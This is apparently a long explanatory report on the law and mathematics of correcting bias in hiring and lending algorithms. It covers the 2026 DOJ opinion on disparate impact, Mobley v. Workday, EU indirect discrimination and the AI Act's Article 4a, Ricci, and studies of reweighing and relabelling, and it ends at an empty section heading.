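The government reads the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection as requiring the law to be colour-blind. It argues that if employers are liable for unequal results whatever they intended, their safest course is to make the results equal, most surely by considering race when hiring. The Justice Department therefore says that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion concludes that disparate impact liability should apply only to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

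Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes three changes to the test:

- The employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and the like count as job-related unless the claimant shows otherwise.
- The claimant must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or some other practice.
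- The claimant's alternative must serve the employer equally well.

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, replied that the opinion misdescribes the test, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They see no conflict with equal protection, and they cite decades of Supreme Court decisions that applied and upheld the standard. They also argue that Congress had the power to enact it under both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment, and that courts don't have to give the office's opinions special weight.

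Former heads of the EEOC have made similar criticisms, according to Husch Blackwell. They object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates would have been promoted. The former EEOC heads also worry that employers will take the opinion as permission to use AI screening tools that nobody has checked against the requirements of the job.

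*Ricci* is a real example of the pressure the government describes, since New Haven said it feared a disparate impact suit. But the majority responded by limiting when an employer may act on such a fear, and left the doctrine in place. One example also doesn't establish how often employers respond to the pressure by hiring according to race. They could instead drop a bad test or find a better one, as the doctrine is meant to encourage.

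The first of the three changes is the hardest to reconcile with the statute. Congress put "business necessity" into Title VII to undo *Wards Cove*, and a test of convenience looks even more lenient than the one Congress rejected. The requirement of clear causation has more support, because the Supreme Court imposed something similar in the 2015 housing case. The third change could matter a lot for models. Leaving sex out of the New York income model made it very slightly less accurate, so under a strict reading an employer could argue that the less accurate version was not equally effective.

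The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions violate equal protection. In its 2015 housing decision, it warned against applying the doctrine in ways that lead to racial quotas. The Court is due to consider the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and its decision could also affect employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

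### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of the doctrine against hiring software is a private suit that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. He says its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead, on the theory that Workday might be acting as the employers' agent. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that she refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026.

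In May 2025 she had provisionally allowed people to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The age discrimination statute also covers disparate impact, but gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and failures to reply from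 the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The arguments show how demanding the first step of a disparate impact claim can be, since the applicants have to identify a practice, show that it was applied to them and connect it to a disparity. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged don't include it. If so, the lack of age data has made the alleged disparity harder to prove but does not rule it out.

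States and cities have been adding their own rules. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must report the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no pass mark. Since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected class. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

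### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law has a similar concept, called indirect discrimination, which the American changes don't affect. Under the EU's directives, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can objectively justify it. The directives cover race and sex in employment and in access to goods and services, but cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly in employment. National laws often go further. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, applies much the same test to all of these attributes.

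Justification depends on proportionality. The organisation needs a legitimate aim, such as hiring people who will do the job well. The practice must be a suitable way to pursue that aim, so a hiring model would have to predict something about the work. It must also be necessary, meaning no less harmful method would do. Finally, the harm to the disadvantaged group must not be out of proportion to the benefit. The organisation has to prove all of this, whereas in the United States the claimant must identify a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can also lose because the harm is disproportionate, even if no less harmful method is available, which the American test doesn't provide for.

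In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice applied these ideas to treatment based on district, which is very like a postcode. To prevent tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a district where most people were Roma, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court said that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with ethnicity. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, and preventing tampering would justify it only if nothing less harmful would work and the burden on residents wasn't excessive. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district but wasn't Roma herself. British law has expressly allowed similar claims since January 2024.

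A claimant in Britain doesn't have to explain why a practice disadvantages a group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a general skills test to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the disparity was enough to require a justification. This helps people who challenge a model they can't inspect, because they can rely on its results.

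In December 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, found indirect discrimination in an algorithm that ignored why workers cancelled shifts. Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy partly by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts, and higher-ranked riders could choose their shifts first. The system treated all late cancellations alike, whether the rider was on strike, was ill or had changed their mind. The court ruled that this put riders who took part in strikes at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo could have avoided this by taking account of why riders were absent.

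## Is it lawful to correct training data by race or sex?

To avoid a disparate impact claim, an employer has to find out how its model treats each group, and may then change the model in response. A rejected applicant could call that change disparate treatment, since the employer made it with race or sex in mind. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) that members of majority groups can bring such claims on the same terms as anyone else. If the employer in the ten-applicant example relabels its records, and the new model rejects a man whom the old one would have accepted, he can sue for sex discrimination.

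The closest precedent is about an exam for firefighters.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultancy \$100,000 to write and run the exams. It had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. The results are in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Eligible for immediate promotion |
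|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 10 white |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 7 white, 2 Hispanic |

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used these results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city discarded the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued, and the Court ruled for them five to four.

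The majority held that rejecting the results because the top scorers were white was a race-based decision, however good the city's motives. The firefighters argued that fear of a disparate impact suit could never excuse this, or could do so only if the city really was breaking the law. The city argued that an honest belief that it was breaking the law was enough. The Court chose a standard in between, requiring an employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it didn't act.

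New Haven had no such basis. The pass rates for Black and Hispanic candidates were far below four-fifths of the white rate, but a gap is only the first step of a disparate impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The consultants had interviewed officers, ridden with them on duty and based the questions on approved manuals. The written exam counted for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%. A different weighting would have let the city consider Black candidates, but the city had no evidence that it was equally valid. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt the exams, whose 60/40 weighting came from a union contract.

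Timing mattered to the majority. Candidates had studied for months, expecting the results to count. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the city he had spent over \$1,000 on study materials and paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. The Supreme Court held that an employer can't discard results because of race once it has set its criteria and people have relied on them, unless it has the strong evidence described above. But it added that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test so that it gives "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race", and much of the legal case for correcting training data relies on that passage.

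### What the Harvard ruling added

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The Court found that the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that their racial categories were crude. It also found that the programmes had no clear end and that, because places were limited, an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if this shows something like courage or determination.

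A model that adds points for race would be very hard to defend under this ruling, because it gives everyone in a category the same credit. Before the ruling, Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, had already warned that courts would probably treat fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", and that the admissions cases ruled out fixed numerical weights for race whatever their purpose. They suggested relying instead on cases about government contracts, which allow numerical remedies for an organisation's own past discrimination. Under that approach, the fictitious university with the 22-point gap might correct the 10 points that the choice of programme doesn't explain, but not the other 12. It would probably need evidence of discrimination beyond the gap itself.

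The Harvard ruling applies directly to public bodies, which the Constitution binds, and to organisations that receive federal money. It doesn't interpret Title VII or the law on credit. Justice Gorsuch argued in a separate opinion that Title VII should have a similar meaning to the law on federal funding because the wording is similar. But the Court hasn't overruled two decisions, from 1979 and 1987, that let employers adopt limited affirmative action plans under Title VII. The ruling also concerned race, and the Constitution allows distinctions by sex somewhat more readily, though Title VII generally treats the two alike.

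### From measuring gaps to separate thresholds

Pauline Kim, the law professor who criticised the Justice Department's June opinion, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that much of this debate should instead start by asking whether a particular use of race is discrimination at all. If it is not, the employer does not need the special justification that affirmative action requires. The table applies her approach to American employers. The ratings are estimates because there was no case law on the exact point when she wrote.

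| What the employer does | Legal exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measures results by group | Low | Nobody's score changes |
| Replaces a bad label or removes a biased feature | Low | The change has a reason besides the groups' results |
| Chooses among equally good models that don't use the trait | Low to moderate | One rule applies to everyone, but its results by group influenced the choice |
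| Relabels, reweighs or resamples the training data | Moderate, or higher if equal rates are the only aim | The finished model can ignore the trait, but the correction uses it to change results |
| Lets a feature count differently for each group | High for employment tests | Title VII bans altering test results by group |
| Uses separate thresholds or adds points by group | Highest | Title VII expressly bans both for employment tests |

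Measuring is legally the safest step, but it can be awkward in practice. American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except for home loans, so they estimate it from names and addresses. A measured gap can also become evidence against the organisation that measured it. That is presumably why the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that employers consider audits under legal privilege, which can keep them confidential.

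As an example of a safe correction, Kim imagines supervisors who gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. An employer that removes these ratings from its data does so because of race, but white employees lose only an unfair advantage.

The legality of Kamiran and Calders' methods is less clear. Kim cites them when she lists oversampling an under-represented group as a safe correction, but she also thinks courts will probably object to a model designed to produce proportional results for their own sake. Kamiran and Calders resample until both groups have the same acceptance rate, which is closer to aiming for proportional results than to correcting under-representation. Collecting more women's records so that a model predicts better for women would be much easier to defend.

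According to Kim, a designer is in a stronger legal position if they can give a substantive reason for each change, such as unreliable data. This favours local massaging over full relabelling, because local massaging preserves the part of a gap that an accepted factor explains. The same reasoning favours removing group membership from the finished model, because a reweighed model that includes it can work like separate thresholds for each group, as it did in Ionescu's simulation of illness.

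Separate thresholds worked best in several of the earlier comparisons, but in hiring they carry the most legal risk. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on "employment related tests". Congress wanted to stop race-norming, which compares candidates only with others of their own race. Feldman's repair, which replaces each score according to the person's rank within their group, is almost the same procedure. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, cites an appeals court's view that equalising the groups' average scores, or adding ten points for Black candidates, would also be race-norming. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests, and have accepted 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women as equally demanding.

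Kim points out that a model that uses past records may not be an "employment related test". The ban also doesn't cover lending or housing. Kim still expects courts to object if an organisation uses race to reach a fixed distribution of results.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the law restricts the use of protected traits less than many people assume. She distinguishes using different thresholds for different groups from using different "tracks", in which a model uses the trait to decide how much other features should count. For example, a model might give unstable housing less weight for Black defendants if it predicts reoffending less well for them than for white defendants. Kim thinks such a model can be lawful because it needn't consistently favour one group, as some members of each group may gain and others lose.

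The argument for tracks is weaker in hiring, where the 1991 ban applies, than in fields the ban doesn't cover. Bent imagines a city whose written exam predicts success well for white candidates and whose field test predicts it well for everyone else. Weighting the two tests differently by race would be more accurate, but he concludes that it would still break the law.

### Changing the model before anyone is scored

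In *Ricci*, the city discarded an exam after firefighters had taken it. An employer that corrects its training data changes the model before it scores new applicants, and Kim argues that this difference in timing matters a great deal. Hardly anyone prepares for months to be scored by a particular model, so changing it rarely upsets expectations like those of the firefighters.

Kim also argues that there is no single correct model that the corrected one departs from. Developers choose the data, the features and the algorithm, and some steps are random. Research she cites found that removing one person's record from the training data could change the decision about someone else. A rejected white applicant may therefore be able to show only that the correction changed his chances. Recruiting more widely also changes applicants' chances, and courts have allowed employers to recruit more widely.

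Bent agrees that timing might matter, but thinks a race-aware constraint is probably disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it, because a person chose to make the program take race into account. Under *Ricci*, a good motive doesn't change that. He also thinks causation is easy to test in principle. A rejected applicant who obtains the program and its data through a lawsuit could remove the constraint and run the program again. If it then accepts him, he has unusually strong evidence that the constraint caused his rejection.

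Bent's test works better for some models than for others. An ordinary logistic regression gives the same result whenever it is fitted to the same records, so fitting it with and without the weights would show exactly whom reweighing affected. With a neural network, the answer may vary from run to run. Suppose 70 of 100 networks trained on the uncorrected data accept a job applicant, and 55 of 100 trained on the corrected data do. The correction lowered his chance by 15 percentage points, but nobody can say whether he would have got the job without it. He might still have a case, because Title VII also covers decisions in which race was only one motivating factor.

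The Justice Department goes further than Bent. Its Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, relabelling records to raise one race's acceptance rate is unlawful no matter when the employer does it, and leaving race out of the finished model is no defence. The office also argues that disparate-impact liability pressures nearly every employer to consider race, because nearly every selection method has a disparate impact on some group.

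The office has mixed support for its claim about neutral steps. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting case in which the Supreme Court said that strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, applies if race played a role in a government decision, so the case matters most to public bodies. The office also cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to admissions changes at a selective public school in Virginia. The school had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top pupils from each middle school. An appeals court had upheld the changes, and the Supreme Court's refusal left that ruling in place without endorsing it.

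The claim is also hard to reconcile with another part of the opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can be evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer can't recognise such an alternative without comparing results by race, and it would then have to adopt the alternative partly because of those results. If that were also discrimination, the employer could be liable whether it adopted the alternative or refused it.

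### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Because of model multiplicity, an organisation can look for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups. Suppose a lender's current model approves 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. The lender fits 200 other models, using different features, settings and samples of the data. It keeps race in a separate file and uses it only to compare the models' results, not to score applicants. One model predicts defaults as well as the current one and approves 49% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86, so the lender adopts it.

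*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives to a company's model almost always exist and that companies should have a duty to look for them. Applicants can rarely search for themselves, because the company has the data and knows how it built the model. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models that either finds a less discriminatory model meeting the lender's performance requirements or proves that none exists. Tests of the method on consumer finance data showed that ordinary training can produce avoidable disparities. Such a proof holds only for the type of model and the data examined, so a lender might still find an alternative by collecting better information.

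Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, are more cautious about what a search can establish. A model that looks better on one set of records may not be better for new applicants. The more models a lender tries, the more likely it is that the best-scoring model did well partly by chance, so the lender should check that model on records not used in the search. They conclude that a formula alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm, and that courts will also have to judge what search was reasonable.

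In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had used openly available software to find alternatives to some credit card lenders' models. The alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well. An independent monitor also identified alternatives at Upstart, an online lending company, but the monitor and Upstart couldn't agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up, and they still disagreed when the monitor issued its final report in 2024. Because the bureau has removed its effects test, lenders outside the mortgage market have much less legal pressure to look for such alternatives.

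Searching for features to remove from a model to close a gap between groups becomes legally riskier as the search becomes more automatic. Kim sees little problem with a designer removing an irrelevant school activity after finding that it widens a racial gap. She is unsure about software that keeps removing features or adjusting the model until the gap disappears. Such software can also favour people for resembling the disadvantaged group, as Lipton's constraint favoured men with long hair.

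### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European law restricts the use of some of the data that a correction requires. Unless an exception applies, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European employer therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to reweigh its records by sex, but it also needs an exception to reweigh them by ethnicity or disability.

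The EU's AI Act allows some use of special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. This permission originally covered only providers (developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories "to the extent strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction". Organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that provide or use other AI systems and models, may now do so where possible bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination.

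Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same conditions:

- The task "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data".
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- The data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
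- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data wouldn't do.

The article falls under an existing GDPR exception for processing that EU or national law permits because of a substantial public interest. The European Union now describes bias detection and correction as such an interest. The exception can be more useful than consent, since a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so an organisation also needs an ordinary legal basis and must tell people how it uses their data.

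Relabelling and reweighing meet these conditions more easily than some other corrections, because an employer can relabel or reweigh its records by ethnicity, fit a model that ignores ethnicity and then delete the ethnicity data. Separate thresholds and feature repair are difficult to combine with deletion, because they need each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system is in use. Checking the model again a year later could require collecting that data again, and the ban on access by other parties seems to make outside audits difficult.

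The AI Act permits bias correction but doesn't always require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias and address it, but the Omnibus moved the deadlines for these systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for anyone else. While the law was still a proposal, the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that it made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. EDF argued that easier processing is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The final text keeps the old rule's safeguards, which partly addresses the privacy concern, but it doesn't add the stronger duties EDF wanted. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply but warned against lowering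 the protection of personal data.

### Limits on positive action in the EU

Article 4a permits the use of data but doesn't make the resulting decisions lawful. EU equality law allows positive action (measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages), but the EU's Court of Justice has limited it in employment cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each candidate individually and could choose the man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

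A separate threshold that lets in lower-scoring women looks much like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, at least if the scores measure merit fairly. But if past recruiters marked women down, an employer could argue that correcting the records is not positive action, because it removes an advantage for men instead of creating one for women. The employer would need evidence that the records are wrong. An employer that equalizes men's and women's acceptance rates without such evidence is closer to the automatic preference in *Kalanke*, even if its finished model doesn't use sex as an input.

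## Does correcting a biased dataset distort it?

Correcting accurate records makes them less accurate, so evidence that the records are wrong matters. Relabelling, reweighing and resampling can't provide that evidence. They remove a gap between two groups' acceptance rates whether it came from a recruiter's prejudice or from real differences between the applicants.

### The cost if the records are right

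If the employer in the ten-applicant example judged everyone correctly, relabelling applicant 4 as unsuitable and applicant 7 as suitable adds two errors to the table. A model that learned the new table perfectly would be wrong about two of the ten applicants.

Kamiran and Calders proved that there is no cheaper way for a perfect model to close the gap while accepting the same number of people. With $n_w$ women and $n_m$ men among $n$ people, the smallest possible loss is

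$$\text{loss of accuracy}=2\cdot\frac{n_w}{n}\cdot\frac{n_m}{n}\cdot(\text{reduction in the gap})$$

When the two groups are the same size, accuracy falls by half as much as the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, so closing a 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points. Accepting one more woman and one fewer man makes two errors and narrows the gap by a fixed amount, and no other pair of errors narrows it more.

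Closing a gap in acceptance rates requires fewer changes when one group is small. If women are a tenth of the applicants, closing a 40-point gap means changing 7.2% of decisions when the total number of acceptances is fixed. If the employer can change that total, it can leave decisions about men alone and change only 4%. When the groups are the same size, the share of decisions that must change is the same whether or not the total is fixed.

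Correction also reduces accuracy less when the model makes mistakes, as real models do. If a model is right 80% of the time and the employer reverses some of its decisions at random, then out of every ten reversals, eight turn a right decision into a wrong one and two do the opposite. Ten reversals therefore add six errors, instead of the ten they would add if the model were always right, so closing the 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 12 points instead of 20. Reversing decisions about borderline people lowers accuracy even less, but each reversal adds more errors as the employer has to move further from the borderline.

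Besides reducing accuracy, pushing a good model towards equal selection rates is likely to spoil its calibration. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, and *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proves that the closer such scores come to the best possible ones, the further they move from demographic parity and equalized odds.

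Suppose the lender should approve only applicants with at least an 86% chance of repaying. Its records are accurate, and its applicants fall into two groups of equal size. In group A, 80% would repay, and in group B, 60% would. Reweighing multiplies the odds of repayment in the data by about 1.56 for group B and 0.58 for group A. A score of 86% then corresponds to a true chance of about 79% in group B and 91% in group A.

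The lender would refuse people in group A whose chance of repaying is 90%, although lending to them is profitable. Among borrowers in group B who just reach the new cutoff, about 21 in 100 would default, compared with 14 in 100 under the original rule. Someone who defaults can lose their collateral and their access to credit for years, so the correction would harm some of the people it was supposed to help.

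### Accurate about what?

Kamiran and Calders also describe a correction that hardly anyone would object to. Several researchers survey patients in different hospitals and answer vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. The researcher in Eindhoven is quicker than the others to judge a patient anxious. A model trained on the surveys would predict unusually high anxiety in Eindhoven, and it would look accurate when tested on more surveys by the same researchers. Removing the difference between hospitals would make the model look less accurate on those tests, but the model would probably describe the patients better.

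The same reasoning applies to the ten applicants if the employer should have accepted applicant 7 and rejected applicant 4. A model that reproduces the relabelled table would then be right about all ten people, although it would agree with the employer about only eight. A model that reproduces the original table would agree with the employer about all ten and so repeat both mistakes. If the employer tested the two models against its own records, it would choose the worse one. The theorem about the accuracy lost through correction still holds, but "accuracy" there means agreement with the employer.

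Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on high accuracy is debatable if the labels come from a biased process. They still used accuracy as a measure because any alternative requires an assumption about which labels are wrong, and a test based on that assumption would favour correction methods built on the same assumption.

Even when the records do contain errors, a correction may not fix them. Suppose the employer's real mistakes were rejecting applicant 9 and accepting applicant 2. Relabelling applicants 4 and 7 would leave both mistakes in place and add two more. The table would then be right about only six people, even though the gap between men and women would be zero. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. Balancing the share of positive labels isn't enough, because changing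 the wrong patients' labels can make the data less accurate.

### Experiments in which the truth is known

Real datasets seldom record what the right decision would have been, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated people with two labels each. The first was correct and unrelated to the protected attribute, so the groups had equal base rates. The second was the label a biased process recorded, and the researchers controlled how often bias made it differ from the first. They trained models on the biased labels and scored the models' predictions against both sets of labels.

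The models with more equal selection rates sometimes looked worse than an ordinary model when tested against the biased labels, but they outperformed it when tested against the correct ones, and their lead grew as the researchers added more bias. The same pattern appeared in the COMPAS records, where the researchers treated recorded reoffending as the truth, added bias to it, and chose test cases so that the groups' true rates matched.

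Part of this result follows from the assumptions. If the groups' true rates are equal, a model that gives them different rates must be wrong about some people. Wick and colleagues point out that the improvement still wasn't guaranteed, since a model that decides at random also gives equal rates.

The paper's most informative test left the unequal base rates in the COMPAS records unchanged. Equalising selection rates then lowered accuracy when there was little label bias and raised it when label bias was high enough. Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference accepted the paper because they found the idea important, but they remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

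### Missing people

Wick and colleagues also tested sampling bias by leaving out some of the protected group's positive examples. An ordinary model trained on this data was unfair to the protected group. Reweighing the data and penalizing unequal average scores in the training data each overcorrected, making the model unfair to everyone else.

Favier and colleagues explain how a correction can overshoot. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and half of each group has a degree. In both groups, 80% of the people with a degree can do the job, as can 20% of those without one. The best simple rule is to accept everyone with a degree, which selects 50% of each group.

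Now suppose half the capable people in group B are missing from the records. Of the 75 people who remain, 30 have a degree, so the same rule selects 40% of the recorded members of group B, compared with 50% of group A. The rule looks unfair although it is exactly right. To equalise the rates in these records, an employer would have to accept some people in group B who probably can't do the job, or reject some in group A who probably can.

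One method that Wick and colleagues tested avoided this problem by applying the penalty to a separate, unlabeled dataset from which nobody was missing. That model's selection rates stayed nearly equal however many people were missing from the training data. An employer could try this with a complete list of its applicants, including those whose results it never recorded, although it wouldn't help if bias affected who applied.

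### Which methods recover the right decisions?

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out mathematically when a method finds the best rule despite biased records. They assume that only group A's records are accurate. They also assume that the best rule for each group selects the same share of people and is wrong equally often, so the groups have equal base rates, and that its mistakes occur at random. The model can use group membership.

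The example with degrees fits these assumptions. If four-fifths of the capable people in group B are missing, the group's records contain 8 capable and 10 incapable people with degrees. A model that only minimises errors will reject everyone in group B, even those with degrees.

Requiring equal opportunity prevents this. The right rule meets the requirement because it selects 80% of the recorded positives in both group A (40 of 50) and group B (8 of 10). A model that rejected all of group B would select none of its positives, so it would also have to reject all of group A. That would avoid 2 errors in group B but add 30 in group A.

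The same comparison gives the general condition. Let $r$ be group B's share of the population, $\eta$ the best rule's error rate and $\beta$ the share of group B's positives still in the records. With only positives missing, equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta-\eta\big]>0$$

The first term is the loss from abandoning the rule in group A, and the second is the loss from abandoning it in group B, which can be negative. Here they are 0.30 and −0.02. The method works because group A's reliable records outweigh group B's unreliable ones, so group A must be large enough and the best rule accurate enough. For example, the method always works if group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, even if the records also omit some of group B's negatives and mislabel some of its positives.

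| Method | Positives missing from group B | Positives in group B mislabelled | Mislabelling, with positives or negatives missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the condition above | Yes, under a similar condition | Yes, under two such conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the condition above | No | No |
| Reweighing | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because it treats them as correct. Suppose nobody is missing from the data, but recruiters recorded half of the capable people in group B as unsuitable. The right rule then selects 30 of the 75 people recorded as unsuitable in group B (40%) and 10 of the 50 in group A (20%). Equalized odds rules it out because these rates differ, so the rule appears too generous to group B.

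Blum and Stangl's version of reweighing gives more weight to group B's positives, without changing any labels, until the group's positive rate matches group A's. With half of the positives mislabelled, group B has 25 positives and 75 negatives, so each positive gets a weight of 3. Among people in group B with a degree, the weighted count goes from 20 positives and 30 negatives to 60 and 30, so the model accepts them. Among those without a degree, it goes from 5 and 45 to 15 and 45, so the model still rejects them. Every decision now matches the best rule.

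The scores are still wrong. People in group B with a degree now score 67%, although 80% of them can do the job, so an employer that accepted only people who scored above 70% would reject them all. This helps to explain why Favier and colleagues, who want to recover the true probabilities, describe reweighing as a remedy for sampling bias but not for label bias. Even for sampling bias, reweighing did worse than they expected in their simulation with random forests, and they couldn't fully explain why.

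Blum and Stangl leave demographic parity out of their table because they consider it inadequate. When people are missing from the records, the 40% and 50% selection rates above support that view, if the employer measures the rates on the biased records. When people are mislabelled, the view seems too pessimistic. Mislabelling doesn't change who is in the records, so the best rule still selects half of each group. Favier and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and it fits the experiments by Wick and colleagues.

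### When the distortion leaves no gap

Blum and Stangl's example of how reweighing fails combines two errors that cancel out. Suppose group B has 800 people, of whom a quarter are qualified. Two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, perhaps because people who expect a hostile reception apply only if they are strong candidates. Recruiters then record half of the qualified people as unsuitable.

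| Group B | Qualified, recorded as suitable | Qualified, recorded as unsuitable | Unqualified | Recorded positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, judged correctly | 200 | 0 | 600 | 25% |
| After two-thirds of the unqualified go missing | 200 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
| After half of the qualified are mislabelled | 100 | 100 | 200 | 25% |

Both groups have a positive rate of 25%, so every weight stays at 1 and reweighing changes nothing. Relabelling and resampling wouldn't change anything either, because they also work from the gap between the groups' rates, which is zero here. An auditor who compared those rates would find no problem, even though the records are wrong for half of the qualified people in group B.

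In these records, half the people with a qualified person's features are labelled positive and half negative. A model trained on the records makes the same number of errors whether it accepts or rejects all of these people, and slightly more mislabelling would make it reject them. Training with an equal opportunity constraint still produces the right rule, because the model can't reject group B's qualified people without also rejecting group A's.

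### How far the results extend

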